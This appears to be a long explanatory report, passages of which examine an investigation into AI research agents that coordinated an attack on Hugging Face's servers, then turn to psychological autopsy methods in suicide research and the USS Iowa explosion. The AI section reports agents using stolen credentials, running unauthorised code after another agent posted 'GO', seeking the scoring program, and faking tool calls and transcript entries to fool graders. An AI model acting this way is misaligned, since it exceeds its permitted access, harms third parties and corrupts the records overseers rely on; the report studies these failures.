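The investigators also had AI agents read the transcripts of the 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. These AI readers marked 97 of the agents as interested in the scoring program and 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' transcripts. Almost every agent had both interests, so the conclusion depends on which one the readers judged to be the main motive. They chose the scoring program for about 60% and solutions or transcripts for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully,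 and they note that the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, one leading agent hoped to retrieve "prior agents' hidden logs", which could have served either purpose.

OpenAI instead emphasizes the search for solutions online, which it calls a primary driver of the incident. It also says, though, that many agents carried on for days after finding the flag because of how they imagined they would be scored. The two accounts agree on most of the facts but suggest different fixes. Better protection for the answers would deter an agent trying to steal them, but not one that already has them and is trying to hide how it got them. In Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder*, Cotra compares the agents to students who steal an answer key and then look for the surveillance footage that could expose them.

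Hugging Face's timeline of the attack on its servers covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July and attributes them to "an autonomous AI agent" driven by several OpenAI models. The transcripts instead show hundreds of separate agents that divided up the work, got in one another's way and occasionally refused to take part. Hugging Face's records are better evidence of what happened to its servers, and Wijk and colleagues relied on the two companies for some of those details. But a list of commands doesn't show whether an attacker wanted answers or information about the scoring.

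The accounts are not fully independent. OpenAI contributed to Hugging Face's timeline (Fortune, 2026) and drew on the outside investigation for its own report, so agreement between the accounts is weaker evidence than agreement between separate inquiries. The accounts also differ on some details. Wijk and colleagues describe an agent finding two working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July, while OpenAI reports 14.

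The evidence that the agents knew they were out of bounds is stronger than the evidence for their motive. Many wrote that Hugging Face was outside their task, and one reasoned, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Claude Mythos 5 had kept arguing that its targets were simulated, but these agents made no such argument. The scan for statements about being out of bounds covered only 10 to 30 transcripts, so it doesn't show how common they were. A search of all 1,300 transcripts found between three and six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

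The investigators couldn't test other explanations because they didn't have the research model, which OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted after the incident. One staff member suggested that the agents' training in teamwork might have led them to treat messages from other agents as instructions. OpenAI describes a case consistent with this, in which an agent hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO". Replaying that run with and without the message would show whether the message caused the agent to proceed.

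### Checking the records

On the third visit, an AI agent searched the transcripts for the source of each of 100 newly drawn messages. It found the exact action behind 93 and a probable author for six more, but couldn't trace the last one. In some of the six cases, the transcript had ended too early or lost a section when the author's container was reset. This search is the basis for the estimate that the transcripts capture a little over 90% of the activity on the board.

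Wijk and colleagues infer that the agents in their set produced well over 95% of the relevant activity, even though the transcripts don't record all of it. The 95% ranges, which account only for chance error, are roughly 95% to 100% for finding the author and 86% to 97% for finding the action. A separate estimate of the loss from resets, based on how long they lasted, is 3% to 4%. The method can't detect activity that left no message on the board, and some agents also communicated elsewhere.

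The investigators estimated the missing times of individual actions from clock readings that agents happened to receive, for instance in a reply from a website. They tested this method by hiding one known time and predicting it from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 such tests, half the estimates were within 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but one was about nine hours off. Clock readings tend to cluster, so the test mostly covers stretches where estimation is easy.

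OpenAI looked up 20 exact times for the investigators. Ten were for moments when an agent had seen a clock, and the investigators' estimates for these were right to within seconds. The other ten were for actions between clock sightings, and those estimates were right to within a few minutes. This supports the method but can't rule out occasional large errors. If a quarter of the estimates between clock sightings were badly wrong, there would still be about a 6% chance that none of the ten checked were. Most of the story doesn't depend on exact times, but claims about who did something first may. At least three agents appear to have falsified transcript entries before the agent whose method became popular, and the investigators concede that an error in the times could explain this order.

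The faked tool calls are a more serious problem. In about 7% of transcripts (at least 96), the agent appeared to run one command but actually ran another. All the cases the investigators found were small, obvious experiments intended to fool the scoring program. More skilful falsification would be harder to spot, but the investigators argue that if it had happened, they would expect to find some cases of intermediate skill too. Their search also missed at least one known case, so the true figure is probably higher.

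OpenAI's technical report seems to contradict the outside investigation. It states that none of the tampering OpenAI observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be true if the graders and monitors use a different record from the transcripts that OpenAI gave the investigators. If they use the same record, the two accounts conflict on a point that matters for future inquiries.

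At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at once, including central coordinators of the attack. The investigators suspect that something outside the runs ended them, but don't know what. The attack may therefore have faded because the agents stopped running, rather than because they had abandoned it or Hugging Face had defeated them.

### AI agents as investigators

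Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than three people could read, so the investigators handed most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using an estimated $400,000 in computing credits from OpenAI. These agents searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour and produced well over a thousand pages of analysis. The investigators read selected passages themselves but often had to accept the agents' conclusions. They had no time to read much of the output from some searches, including the one on evading security checks.

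The AI analysts made mistakes that went unnoticed for some time. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues believe a competent human with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most such errors.

The analysts also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript they were reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to propose a malicious change to Hugging Face's code and gave it a harmless-sounding description. The AI analyst didn't make clear that this was deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analyst to review the case, it suggested that the first might have been too harsh, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

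This bias matters most for findings that a behavior was absent or rare. The conclusion that agents rarely tried to deceive people relies on AI analysts noticing deception and describing it as such. OpenAI's researchers said their own scans for severe deception had found nothing notable, which offers some support, but the scans were unfinished. The investigators could have measured the bias by having people label a random sample of transcripts and comparing their labels with the AI analysts' labels, but they report no such comparison.

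GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but they doubt they would have noticed. A model from another developer would have had less in common with the agents under investigation, though it might have shared the habit of charitable reading. Axios quotes Greenblatt half-jokingly calling the work a "slop-vestigation" because it relied so heavily on AI.

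### The dispute over independence

OpenAI set the dates, agreed on the questions, supplied the data and could remove any non-public information from the report except its general scope and terms. OpenAI also limited verbatim extracts, so the published report quotes less than a third as many passages of the agents' reasoning as the private version. The investigators took no payment apart from the computing credits. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where noted.

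Critics reply that an inquiry on these terms isn't independent, because investigators who displease the company may not be invited back. Some also object that the period agreed for the inquiry excluded both the origins of the agents' cooperation and the takeover of OpenAI's own systems. One proposal is to give outside investigators the same access and editorial freedom as the US National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates air accidents, and to require companies by law to accept such inquiries after serious incidents.

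Wijk and colleagues acknowledge part of this. They write that they knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and that this affected some drafting and redaction decisions. But they stand by their conclusions and call the exercise an excellent precedent. OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts, let them question nine researchers in some depth and brought them in while its own inquiry was still running.

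OpenAI's control over the report's text didn't prevent criticism. The published version contains findings awkward for the company, including the falsified transcripts and the agents' preoccupation with the scoring program. OpenAI's control over access to data may have mattered more. On 3 August the investigators asked for broader data, but offered to go ahead without it if they could state the limitations. OpenAI initially accepted that offer because collecting everything would take much longer, and supplied the fuller set only after the second draft had shown how much was missing. If OpenAI hadn't invited the investigators back, they would have published without knowing that agents had altered some of the transcripts.

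## How a psychological autopsy is done and how well its results agree

Wijk and colleagues had to negotiate their questions and access for a single case, and they worked out much of their method as they went along. Psychological autopsy has had far longer to develop a routine. It dates from the late 1950s, when the Los Angeles coroner asked three people for help. One of them, Shneidman, coined the name, according to Kreuze and colleagues.

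### One death or many

The coroner needed to classify individual deaths, which involves asking whether a particular person meant to die. The answer can have legal and financial consequences for the people left behind. Kaya and colleagues report that Turkish law doesn't regulate psychological autopsy, but that the country's highest appeal court has in some cases treated a failure to examine the dead person's mental state as a procedural defect.

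Researchers also use the same interviews and records to study what people who died by suicide had in common. They usually start with deaths that a coroner or judge has already ruled to be suicides. *Psychiatric diagnoses in 3275 suicides* (Arsenault-Lapierre, Kim and Turecki, 2004) traces this use to early studies by Robins's group in North America and Barraclough's in Europe. Those studies described only the people who had died, and later studies added comparison groups.

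A researcher can tolerate some wrong diagnoses, because a large difference between groups will usually still show if the errors are similar in both. A coroner has to classify a single death, so can't rely on errors averaging out. The main tests of the method also concern psychiatric diagnoses. A diagnosis of depression may be relevant to a coroner, but it doesn't establish that the person meant to die.

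### From finding the cases to settling the diagnosis

Two studies show how a research protocol works in practice. Chachamovich, Haggarty and colleagues investigated all 120 Inuit suicides in the Canadian territory of Nunavut from 2003 to 2006 (*A psychological autopsy study of suicide among Inuit in Nunavut*, 2013). Sanz-Gómez, Vera-Varela and colleagues studied 412 suicides in Seville, Spain (*Impulsivity and aggression in suicide across age and sex*, 2025).

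In Nunavut, the coroner identified the suicides from physical autopsies, medical records and police information. No family refused outright, so the researchers could include every case. In Seville, 73% of the families the team reached agreed to take part, but the team couldn't reach many others. The study covers only about a third of the area's suicides. People without close relatives are probably under-represented.

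Many people who don't die by suicide also have mental disorders, so researchers need a comparison group to show how common these disorders are in similar people. The Nunavut team matched each person who had died with a living person of the same sex, of about the same age and from the same community. It interviewed relatives and friends of the living people instead of the people themselves, so that both groups were described by others. The Seville team's comparison group was people who had died suddenly from natural causes or accidents, so the informants in both groups were bereaved.

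**Choosing informants.** A parent can describe someone's childhood, while a friend or sibling may know about drug use or relationship problems that the parents never saw. In the Nunavut study, friends were the most common informants on the suicides, followed by mothers, siblings and partners. In the Seville study, the main informant was a parent, sibling or child for 71% of the suicides but only 57% of the comparison deaths, so some small differences between the groups might reflect who was interviewed.

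Interviewing people too soon after a death can distress them, but their memories fade if researchers wait too long. The Nunavut team waited at least a year. The Seville team waited at least three months and avoided birthdays and holidays.

Interviews in both studies lasted about two hours. They combined open questions about the person's life with the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM-IV (SCID), which follows the criteria in a standard psychiatric manual. For major depression, the manual requires at least five of nine symptoms during the same two weeks, including low mood or loss of interest. An informant may have noticed that the person stopped sleeping, but may find it harder to say whether the person felt guilty.

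Some standard questions don't suit every setting. One impulsivity scale asks how often a person changes jobs or homes. In Nunavut, where jobs and housing are scarce, people who had neither gave the same answers as people who were settled, so the researchers judged these items unusable.

The Nunavut team also read medical and correctional files. Informants sometimes played down alcohol or drug use that was clear from the medical records.

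The Nunavut interviewers made a provisional diagnosis and wrote an account of each person's life. Staff then removed the circumstances of death and put every verb in the past tense, so that a reader couldn't easily tell who had died. A psychiatrist, a psychologist and a senior research coordinator checked the diagnosis against this account and a summary of the medical records. In one case they changed the diagnosis from adjustment disorder, a reaction to a stressful event, to major depression, because the symptoms after a loss were too severe.

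This disguise only partly protected against bias, because the panel saw the interviewer's diagnosis and the interviewer knew which people had died. The panel also covered seven to ten cases in a session of up to two hours, or roughly 12 minutes per case, so it was reviewing the interviewer's work more than repeating it.

### How much of this is standard

The diagnostic interview is the most standardised part. Both teams used the SCID, but they made different choices almost everywhere else:

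| | Nunavut | Seville |
|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 120 living people | 182 people who had died suddenly |
| Time from suicide to interview | At least 1 year, on average more than 3 | 3 to 18 months |
| Informants | Usually interviewed one at a time, with 2.3 interviews per suicide | Up to seven relatives, who settled discrepancies as a group |
| Final diagnosis | Panel reviewing a disguised account | Meeting of specialists after each interview |

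Investigators who interview a mother and a friend separately can find out that the two disagree. A group interview may resolve the disagreement, but one relative can also persuade the others. Kaya and colleagues note that no protocol is universally accepted, and that results often depend on the investigator's judgement.

Balt, Heesen and colleagues (2023) explored what a national standard in the Netherlands would need. For *Guiding principles for the implementation of a standardized psychological autopsy*, they interviewed 47 people with an interest in the question, including coroners, doctors, officials and bereaved relatives. Twenty-three wanted a uniform procedure. Eighteen suggested a modular interview, with core items for every death and extra ones for particular settings, such as psychiatric hospitals.

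The participants disagreed about the purpose of a psychological autopsy. Seventeen named understanding and preventing suicide, while fewer named informing research, evaluating care or supporting the bereaved. The purpose affects the design, because a hospital reviewing its care needs to know what its staff did, whereas a study of risk factors needs the same information about a comparison group as about the people who died. The participants didn't stress comparison groups, although Balt and colleagues think they can make the results more rigorous. The project produced a set of principles, such as using several sources and evaluating the procedure regularly, but not a tested protocol.

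### Testing the diagnoses

Researchers can most easily test whether two raters reach the same diagnosis from the same interview. For the Nunavut project, a second interviewer listened to 15 recorded interviews from the research group's archive and rated them again. Kappa was 1.0 for schizophrenia, 0.82 for mood disorders and 0.79 for substance abuse. This is good agreement, but both raters heard the same informant's answers, so they could agree on the wrong diagnosis if the informant was wrong.

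Testing validity requires a different source of information about the same person. Kelly and Mann (1996) compared diagnoses from psychological autopsy with those clinicians had made before the person died. Chachamovich and colleagues report that, for 131 people, the kappa between the two sets of diagnoses was 0.65 for personality disorders and 0.84 for other mental disorders, such as depression and schizophrenia.

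An advantage of this comparison is that it studies people who had died. But it can include only people whom a clinician had diagnosed, and their disorders may have been easier to recognise. In the Netherlands, only about 40% of people who die by suicide were receiving mental health care, according to Balt and colleagues. The two diagnoses may also not be independent, since relatives often know the doctor's diagnosis. And if the clinician saw the person long before the death, agreement between the diagnoses is weak evidence about the final weeks.

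*Concordance of DSM-IV Axis I and II diagnoses* (Schneider, Maurer and colleagues, 2004) instead compared what 35 living people reported about themselves with what their informants reported. Kappa was above 0.79 for most mental disorders and above 0.65 for most personality disorders. Agreement on the severity of personality problems varied more, with rank correlations from 0.22 to 0.72. The comparison shows that relatives can often supply the information needed for a diagnosis. But few of the 35 had a disorder, and the informants were not grieving or trying to explain a suicide.

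The Nunavut researchers ran a similar check on 30 people from their living comparison group. Kappa was 0.57 for substance abuse, 0.79 for schizophrenia, 0.83 for personality disorders and 0.84 for mood disorders. Kappa is unstable in samples this small. If informants and subjects agreed that two of the 30 people had a disorder and disagreed about a third, kappa would be 0.78. If they also disagreed about one of the first two, it would be about 0.47.

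Results for personality disorders also vary between studies. *Concordance between patients and informants on the Personality Disorder Examination* (1994), which used a different interview, reports that psychiatric patients and their informants agreed poorly on diagnoses. Patients described more problems, but informants also mentioned many symptoms that the patients hadn't. A person's own account is therefore an imperfect standard for judging whether an informant is right.

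People who have survived a suicide attempt provide a closer comparison. Conner, Duberstein and Conwell (2001), in *The validity of proxy-based data in suicide research*, studied 80 patients aged 50 or over who had been admitted to hospital after an attempt. They compared diagnoses based on interviews with the patients to diagnoses based on interviews with people who knew them. Agreement was substantial for major depression, bipolar disorder and substance dependence, moderate for anxiety disorders and some psychoses, and poor for substance abuse.

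Chachamovich and colleagues report raw agreement of 81% to 100% in this study. That is compatible with the poor result for substance abuse, because raw agreement can easily be high when a diagnosis is uncommon. The Nunavut check also had its lowest kappa for substance abuse, so this diagnosis seems to deserve less confidence than a diagnosis of depression.

Both sets of diagnoses in the study of older patients also drew on the same medical records. This is realistic, since psychological autopsies use records too, but it means the agreement doesn't measure the accuracy of informants alone. If a patient's file already listed bipolar disorder, both diagnoses would probably be bipolar disorder too.

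In the second part of the study, Conner, Conwell and Duberstein (2001) found support for using informants' reports of suicidal behaviour and of some aspects of stressful life events and social support. In *Validity of Best-Estimate Methodology in Assessing Psychosocial Risk Factors*, Chan, Pang and Chiu separately interviewed 71 people in Hong Kong who had attempted suicide and their informants. They found substantial agreement on diagnoses and other risk factors, which suggests that the approach also works outside Western populations.

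But people who survive an attempt may differ from those who die, and their informants know that the person survived. None of these comparisons can show whether a bereaved relative correctly describes the last days of someone who died, because there is no account from that person to check the description against. The results support using informants to diagnose some disorders, especially depression, but they don't validate a conclusion about why someone died or what they intended.

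### How many people had a disorder

The best-known result of psychological autopsy research is that most people who die by suicide had a mental disorder. *Psychological autopsy studies of suicide* (Cavanagh, Carson and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 76 studies. In the 54 studies without a comparison group, the median share of suicides with a disorder was 91%. In the 22 studies with a comparison group, the median was 90% among the suicides and 27% in the comparison group.

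Other reviews cover different sets of studies. Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues averaged the results of 27 studies published up to 2002. *Suicide in the absence of mental disorder?* (Milner, Sveticic and De Leo, 2013) looks for people with no diagnosis in studies from 2000 onwards. *Psychiatric morbidity and suicidal behaviour in low- and middle-income countries* (Knipe, Williams and colleagues, 2019) focuses on poorer countries. *Risk factors for suicide in adults* (Favril, Yu and colleagues, 2022) combines 37 studies from 23 countries, all with comparison groups.

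| Review | Suicides with a disorder | Comparison group with a disorder |
|---|---|---|
| Cavanagh and colleagues | 90% | 27% |
| Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues | 87% | 35% |
| Milner and colleagues | About 63% | Not given |
| Knipe and colleagues | 58% | Not given |
| Favril and colleagues | 71% | 22% |

Part of the variation comes from how researchers look for disorders. Milner and colleagues' figure comes from studies that included personality disorders. In studies that left these out, as many as two-thirds of the suicides had no diagnosis. The number of sources seems to matter too. In Arsenault-Lapierre and colleagues' review, an average of 92% of the suicides had a diagnosis in the 18 studies that combined interviews with official records, compared with 78% in the nine that used only one of the two. A second source may reveal disorders that the first missed. But three of the nine single-source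 studies were Australian and one was a large Chinese study, so differences between countries could explain some of the gap.

Results within Asia vary too widely to support a simple contrast with the West. In the same review, the share of suicides with a diagnosis was 63% in the Chinese study, 88% in an Indian one and 98% in one from Taiwan. The Taiwanese researchers also diagnosed 58% of their comparison group, which suggests either that disorders were unusually common there or that the researchers applied the criteria generously. *Completed Suicide with Violent and Non-Violent Methods in Rural Shandong, China* reports a diagnosis in only 30% of 199 suicides. Milner and colleagues suggest that differences in study design and in how cultures understand and diagnose mental disorder may explain such variation.

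How strongly mental disorder appears to be linked with suicide depends heavily on the comparison group. Researchers usually express the link as an odds ratio, the odds of having a disorder among the suicides divided by the odds in the comparison group. Favril and colleagues obtained a pooled odds ratio of 13.1, but found weaker links in studies that compared suicides with other deaths. In Seville, 87.2% of the suicides and 61.9% of the other sudden deaths involved a mental disorder. The odds are 6.8 and 1.6, so the odds ratio is about 4. The link may be weaker in such comparisons because people who die suddenly have more disorders than the living, or because bereaved relatives report more symptoms whatever the cause of death.

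A high share of diagnoses also doesn't mean that disorders caused the same share of suicides. Researchers estimate that with the population attributable fraction (PAF), the proportion of suicides that would not have happened if nobody had a disorder. If *p* is the share of the general population with a disorder and *OR* is the odds ratio:

$$\text{PAF} = \frac{p\,(OR - 1)}{1 + p\,(OR - 1)}$$

*Population attributable fractions of psychiatric disorders for suicide* (Arafat, Arya and colleagues, 2026) applied this calculation to low- and middle-income countries and estimated an attributable fraction of 62%. With *p* at 13.1%, that implies an odds ratio of about 13.5, since 0.131 × (13.5 − 1) is about 1.64, and 1.64 / (1 + 1.64) is 0.62. Cavanagh and colleagues reported attributable fractions of 47% to 74% in the seven studies that allowed the calculation.

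The formula assumes that disorders cause suicide and that nothing else explains the link. When Favril and colleagues compared estimates from the same studies before and after adjustment for other factors, the odds ratio for any mental disorder fell from 12.1 to 7.7. Arafat and colleagues warn that studies finding no link may have gone unpublished, which would make their estimate too high. They found no suitable data for 119 of 127 countries.

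These averages help a coroner only a little. Suppose the coroner thinks a death is equally likely to be a suicide or an accident, and then learns that the person had a mental disorder. Using Cavanagh and colleagues' figures, the probability of suicide rises from 50% to 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.27), or 77%. But the alternative to suicide here is another sudden death, so the Seville figures are more relevant. With those, the probability rises only to 0.872 / (0.872 + 0.619), or 58%, although most of that comparison group died of natural causes, not accidents.

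## The dispute over whether psychological autopsies are valid

The claim that about nine in ten people who die by suicide had a mental disorder rests largely on diagnoses that researchers made after the death, from what relatives and friends told them. Critics can accept that two trained raters will often agree on such a diagnosis and still doubt that it accurately describes the person who died.

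### The critics' case

Hjelmeland, Dieserud and colleagues published the best-known criticism of the method in *Psychological autopsy studies as diagnostic tools* (2012). They examined the questions that interviewers ask to reach a diagnosis and concluded that relatives can't reliably answer most of them for someone else. Many of the diagnostic criteria concern private experience, such as feeling worthless or no longer enjoying things. Hjelmeland and colleagues wanted researchers to stop diagnosing people this way and instead analyse many informants' accounts of each death.

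Researchers who use the method face the same limit. Freuchen, Kjelsberg and colleagues (2012), in *Differences between children and adolescents who commit suicide and their peers*, studied Norwegian children under 16. They decided that parents couldn't say whether a child had thought about suicide, so they asked whether the child had shown an interest in it, for instance by reading or talking about it. Parents can answer that question, but their answers don't establish whether the child was considering suicide.

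Critics also object that interviewers usually know how the person died, and that readers treat the diagnosis as the cause of death. Hjelmeland and Knizek (2017), in *Suicide and mental disorders*, call the evidence for the 90% figure weak and blame its acceptance on ideology and vested interests among influential professionals. Pouliot and De Leo (2006) wanted researchers to pay more attention to people's social circumstances and less to diagnoses.

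*Misvisende om selvmordsforebygging* (2020), a Norwegian commentary on suicide prevention, quotes an estimate that 96% to 98% of patients with mood disorders will not die by suicide. That is compatible with the 90% figure. Suppose 100 people in a population of a million die by suicide in a year, and 90 of them had a mental disorder. If 27% of the population has a disorder, as in the comparison groups that Cavanagh and colleagues reviewed, then 90 of 270,000 people with a disorder die by suicide that year, or one in 3,000. A diagnosis is therefore a very poor predictor of whether a particular person will die by suicide. The disorder could still be a cause, just as smoking causes lung cancer although most smokers never get it. The objection about informants is more serious, because if the diagnoses are wrong, there is no link between mental disorder and suicide to explain.

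### Six sources of error

Freuchen and colleagues interviewed parents an average of ten years after the suicide. They expected the parents of a living teenager to have trouble recalling what the child was like at 12, so they compared the suicides with children who had died in accidents during the same period. Those parents were also remembering a child who had died suddenly at that age. If 40% of the children who died by suicide and 20% of those who died in accidents had a problem, and half of the parents in each group who once knew about it had forgotten, the study would find rates of 20% and 10%. Both rates would be too low, but the rate would still be higher among the suicides. This reasoning does not hold if a suicide changes what parents remember.

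Bereaved people search for a reason for the death, and this may well change how they remember the time before it. An ordinary quarrel or a quiet week can come to look like a warning sign, while the parents of a child hit by a car have less cause to go back over the previous month. In the Norwegian study, 60% of parents whose child had died by suicide reported a stressful conflict shortly before the death, compared with 12% of the other parents. About half described the child as vulnerable or touchy, compared with about one in ten of the other parents. But the two groups did not differ significantly in psychiatric diagnoses. A search for meaning could produce this pattern, since it is easier to reinterpret a child's temperament than to describe symptoms that meet a list of diagnostic criteria. However, the study had only about 40 children in each group, so it could also have missed a real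 difference in diagnoses.

Some of the conflicts are hard to dismiss as reinterpretation. Freuchen, Kjelsberg and Grøholt (2012) report in a companion paper, *Suicide or accident?*, that 16 of the 24 children who had been in a conflict died within hours of it. The researchers also saw no discrepancies between the parents' accounts and the police reports, although the police may have heard about the conflicts from the same parents.

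*Life Events and Coping Strategies Among Young People Who Died by Suicide* (Werbart Törnblom, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2021) compared 63 young people in Stockholm who died by suicide with 62 who died suddenly and violently in other ways and 104 who were living. Both groups who died had experienced more childhood adversity than the living group. Those who died by suicide also had more stressful events in their last year than those who died violently in other ways. Since relatives in both groups were bereaved, grief alone doesn't explain that difference. But the relatives' search for meaning could explain it, because people looking for the reason for a suicide probably concentrate on the last year.

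Guilt can lead relatives to leave out some facts or overemphasize others. A father who blames himself may not mention a family row, or may dwell on his son's depression because an illness is easier to live with. Families may also resist the finding of suicide. Eight of the 42 Norwegian families in the suicide group (19%) were unsure whether the death had been a suicide or an accident, compared with one of the 42 in the accident group. Some of these doubts may have been justified. Freuchen and colleagues compared the risk factors in each case to look for misclassified deaths and found few, but they thought some of the suicides could have been labelled uncertain.

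The usual reply is to interview several people and check their accounts against records. This helps with facts an outsider could know, such as a dismissal from work, but less with something the whole family wants to keep private.

Low participation can bias a study even when every informant is accurate. Of the 91 Norwegian families who had lost a child to suicide, only 41 (45%) took part, partly because the ethics committee let the researchers send each family no more than two letters. The children whose families did not take part were of similar age and had died in similar ways, but the researchers knew nothing about their mental health. A quarter of the children in the study had a psychiatric diagnosis, so the figure for all 91 could be anywhere from 11%, if none of the other 50 had one, to 66%, if all of them did. The true figure is unlikely to be at either extreme, but the study can't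 narrow the range. Werbart Törnblom and colleagues followed up their letters with phone calls and covered 84% of the suicides in their area, so low participation is a weakness of particular studies more than of the method.

Many studies also use different kinds of informant for the two groups. *Mental Disorder in Elderly Suicides* used medical records and interviews with informants to diagnose 85 people who had died by suicide, but interviewed 153 living people of similar age directly. It found a disorder in 97% of the suicides and 18% of the living group. *Are school difficulties an early sign for mental disorder diagnosis* has the same imbalance. A living man may hide his drinking from an interviewer, while a widow may freely describe her late husband's, which would exaggerate the difference between the groups. Living people can also report fears that their relatives never noticed, which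 would reduce the difference. Unequal informants are unlikely to account for a gap of 79 percentage points, but they make its true size uncertain.

Werbart Törnblom and colleagues reduced this problem by interviewing both the young people in the living group and their parents. But this meant they averaged 2.3 interviews for each living person and only 1.7 for each suicide, so they had more chances to discover problems among the living.

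Finally, an interviewer who knows that someone died by suicide may ask more follow-up questions about low mood, or count a borderline symptom as present. One researcher conducted all 436 interviews in the Stockholm study and weighed conflicting answers herself. One psychiatrist conducted all the Norwegian interviews and made the diagnoses. A second psychiatrist made independent, blinded diagnoses for a small sample and agreed well with the first (a kappa of 0.82). The second set of diagnoses protects somewhat against biased scoring, but not against questions that the first psychiatrist left out.

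### What better methods can fix

Defenders treat many of these objections as reasons to improve the method. Conner and colleagues made detailed recommendations in the two parts of *The next generation of psychological autopsy studies*. The first (2011) covers how to ask about mental disorders and life events, and the second (2012) covers when to interview informants, how to choose them and how to combine their accounts.

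Comparing suicides with other sudden deaths corrects for much of the effect of fading memory and part of the effect of informants' search for meaning. Additional informants and records make it harder for one relative to control the story. Documents from before the death are particularly useful because hindsight can't have changed them. For *The Role of Adolescence in Development Paths Toward Suicide*, investigators interviewed each informant two or three times, checked the answers against hospital files, and used diaries and appointment books when available. However, knowing about the suicide may still influence which entries an investigator considers important.

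The best reply to the objection about private experience comes from the studies in which living people and their informants answered the same questions separately. The two sets of answers usually led to the same diagnosis of depression, which should not happen if informants were guessing. But two accounts can lead to the same diagnosis without agreeing on the symptoms. Major depression requires five of nine symptoms, so a woman might qualify partly because she reports guilt and trouble concentrating, while her husband's account qualifies her partly because he reports poor sleep and weight loss. The diagnosis could be right even if he is wrong about what she felt.

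Defenders can also cite studies that record diagnoses first and then follow people over time. These studies also find more suicides among people with mental disorders, and neither a relative's grief nor an interviewer's knowledge of the suicide could have influenced the diagnoses. They are good evidence that the link is real, but weaker evidence for the 90% figure, because they often miss disorders that no clinician had diagnosed.

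The review by Cavanagh and colleagues calls the method "the most direct technique currently available" for studying what precedes a suicide. In Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Suicide Under the Microscope* (2026), Johns Hopkins researcher Paul Nestadt says he uses it because he expected the important factors to be too subtle to appear in medical records. He also wants to know whether particular groups, such as retired athletes, have anything in common. Relatives may be the only people who can describe these factors, but they may still be unable to report what the person intended.

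### The explosion on the USS Iowa

The central question after an explosion on the battleship USS Iowa was whether it was intentional. On 19 April 1989, five bags of powder ignited in the centre gun of the ship's second turret while the breech was still open, killing 47 sailors, including Clayton Hartwig, the captain of that gun.

Naval History and Heritage Command's *H-029-4*, the Navy's history of the case, describes how Hartwig came under suspicion. His family told officials that he had a $50,000 life insurance policy, which paid double for accidental death and named a friend on the ship as beneficiary. The Navy's report left out that he had bought the policy more than two years earlier. Investigators then learned that he owned publications on dirty tricks and improvised weapons, had experimented with explosives, often talked about death and had fallen out with the friend. They also heard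 that he had attempted suicide at school. His family and some friends disputed parts of this account.

Navy sources told reporters that Hartwig had acted because a sexual relationship with the friend had ended, but investigators found no evidence of such a relationship. One sailor implicated Hartwig under intense questioning, then retracted his statement when asked to sign it. Later documents and testimony to Congress still included the statement, with no mention that he had retracted it.

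The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) contributed an "equivocal death analysis", a psychological reconstruction used when a death could be suicide, accident or murder. The Navy concluded that Hartwig had caused the explosion to kill himself. *APA's expert panel in the congressional review of the USS Iowa incident* (Poythress, Otto and colleagues, 1993) describes the FBI's analysis as the main support for that conclusion.

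The Navy also reasoned by elimination. Its engineers had tested every accidental cause they could think of and believed they had ruled them all out, which left a deliberate act. They first proposed that Hartwig had put an electronic timer between the powder bags, then switched to a chemical igniter when laboratory analysis contradicted this.

The House Armed Services Committee reviewed the case, and the American Psychological Association organised a panel of 12 psychologists to assess the FBI's work. In March 1990 the committee's investigators concluded that the Navy had "only a hypothesis, and a tenuous one at that", as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Poythress and colleagues attribute the committee's criticism partly to the psychologists' reviews.

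Later checks also undermined the Navy's physical evidence. Congress's audit office, the GAO, asked Sandia National Laboratories, a government weapons laboratory, to review the Navy's technical work. Conahan (1990) told the Senate in *Battleships* that the Navy could no longer find the fibres it had treated as a significant trace of the device. Sandia's final report, published in the GAO's *U.S.S. Iowa Explosion* (1991), found similar fibres and chemical traces on the shells from the two neighbouring guns, and in grooves on the centre gun's shell that the blast could not have reached. Some of the chemicals were ingredients of a fluid that crews used to maintain the guns and workers had used to free the shell after the explosion.

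Sandia also found a possible accident that the Navy had missed. The rammer, a machine that pushes the powder into the gun, had driven the bags too far and squeezed them against the shell. Tests showed that ramming them at high speed could break pellets of powder and set off the charge. The Navy's earlier tests had used bags filled mostly with wooden pellets, so they couldn't have detected this. Sandia estimated that one in six randomly selected sets of bags would be sensitive to such an impact, and that a high-speed ram would ignite about one in 11 of those:

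$$0.166 \times 0.087 \approx 0.0144$$

That is about a 1 in 70 chance, although given the uncertainty in the tests it could be as high as 1 in 16. The rammer's operator was taking part in his first live firing, but Sandia could not establish how fast he had rammed the powder or why it went too far. Sandia found "no explicit physical evidence" of a chemical igniter, called a high-speed ram a possible cause, and doubted that anyone would ever fully explain the explosion.

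The Navy maintained that no plausible accidental cause could be established. But in October 1991 its new chief, Admiral Frank Kelso, said there was no clear and convincing proof against Hartwig, and he expressed regret to the family.

### How far the experts agreed

The review was unusual because a group of experts assessed the same reconstruction. In *An Empirical Study of the Reports of APA's Peer Review Panel*, Otto, Poythress and colleagues (1993) analysed reports from 14 experts who advised the committee. Eleven criticised the conclusions of the Navy and the FBI, but the experts' other judgements varied considerably, and they agreed only on broad categories.

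The experts all assessed the same case, so comparing their opinions tests judgement better than comparing two coroners who handled different deaths, though it is still only one case. The 11 to 3 vote doesn't establish that Hartwig was innocent, because experts can reject the FBI's reasoning without knowing what happened in the turret. But if experienced professionals disagree about details such as a man's state of mind, an investigator who consults only one can't tell how much the answer depends on the choice of expert.

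### Why a verdict on one person is weaker

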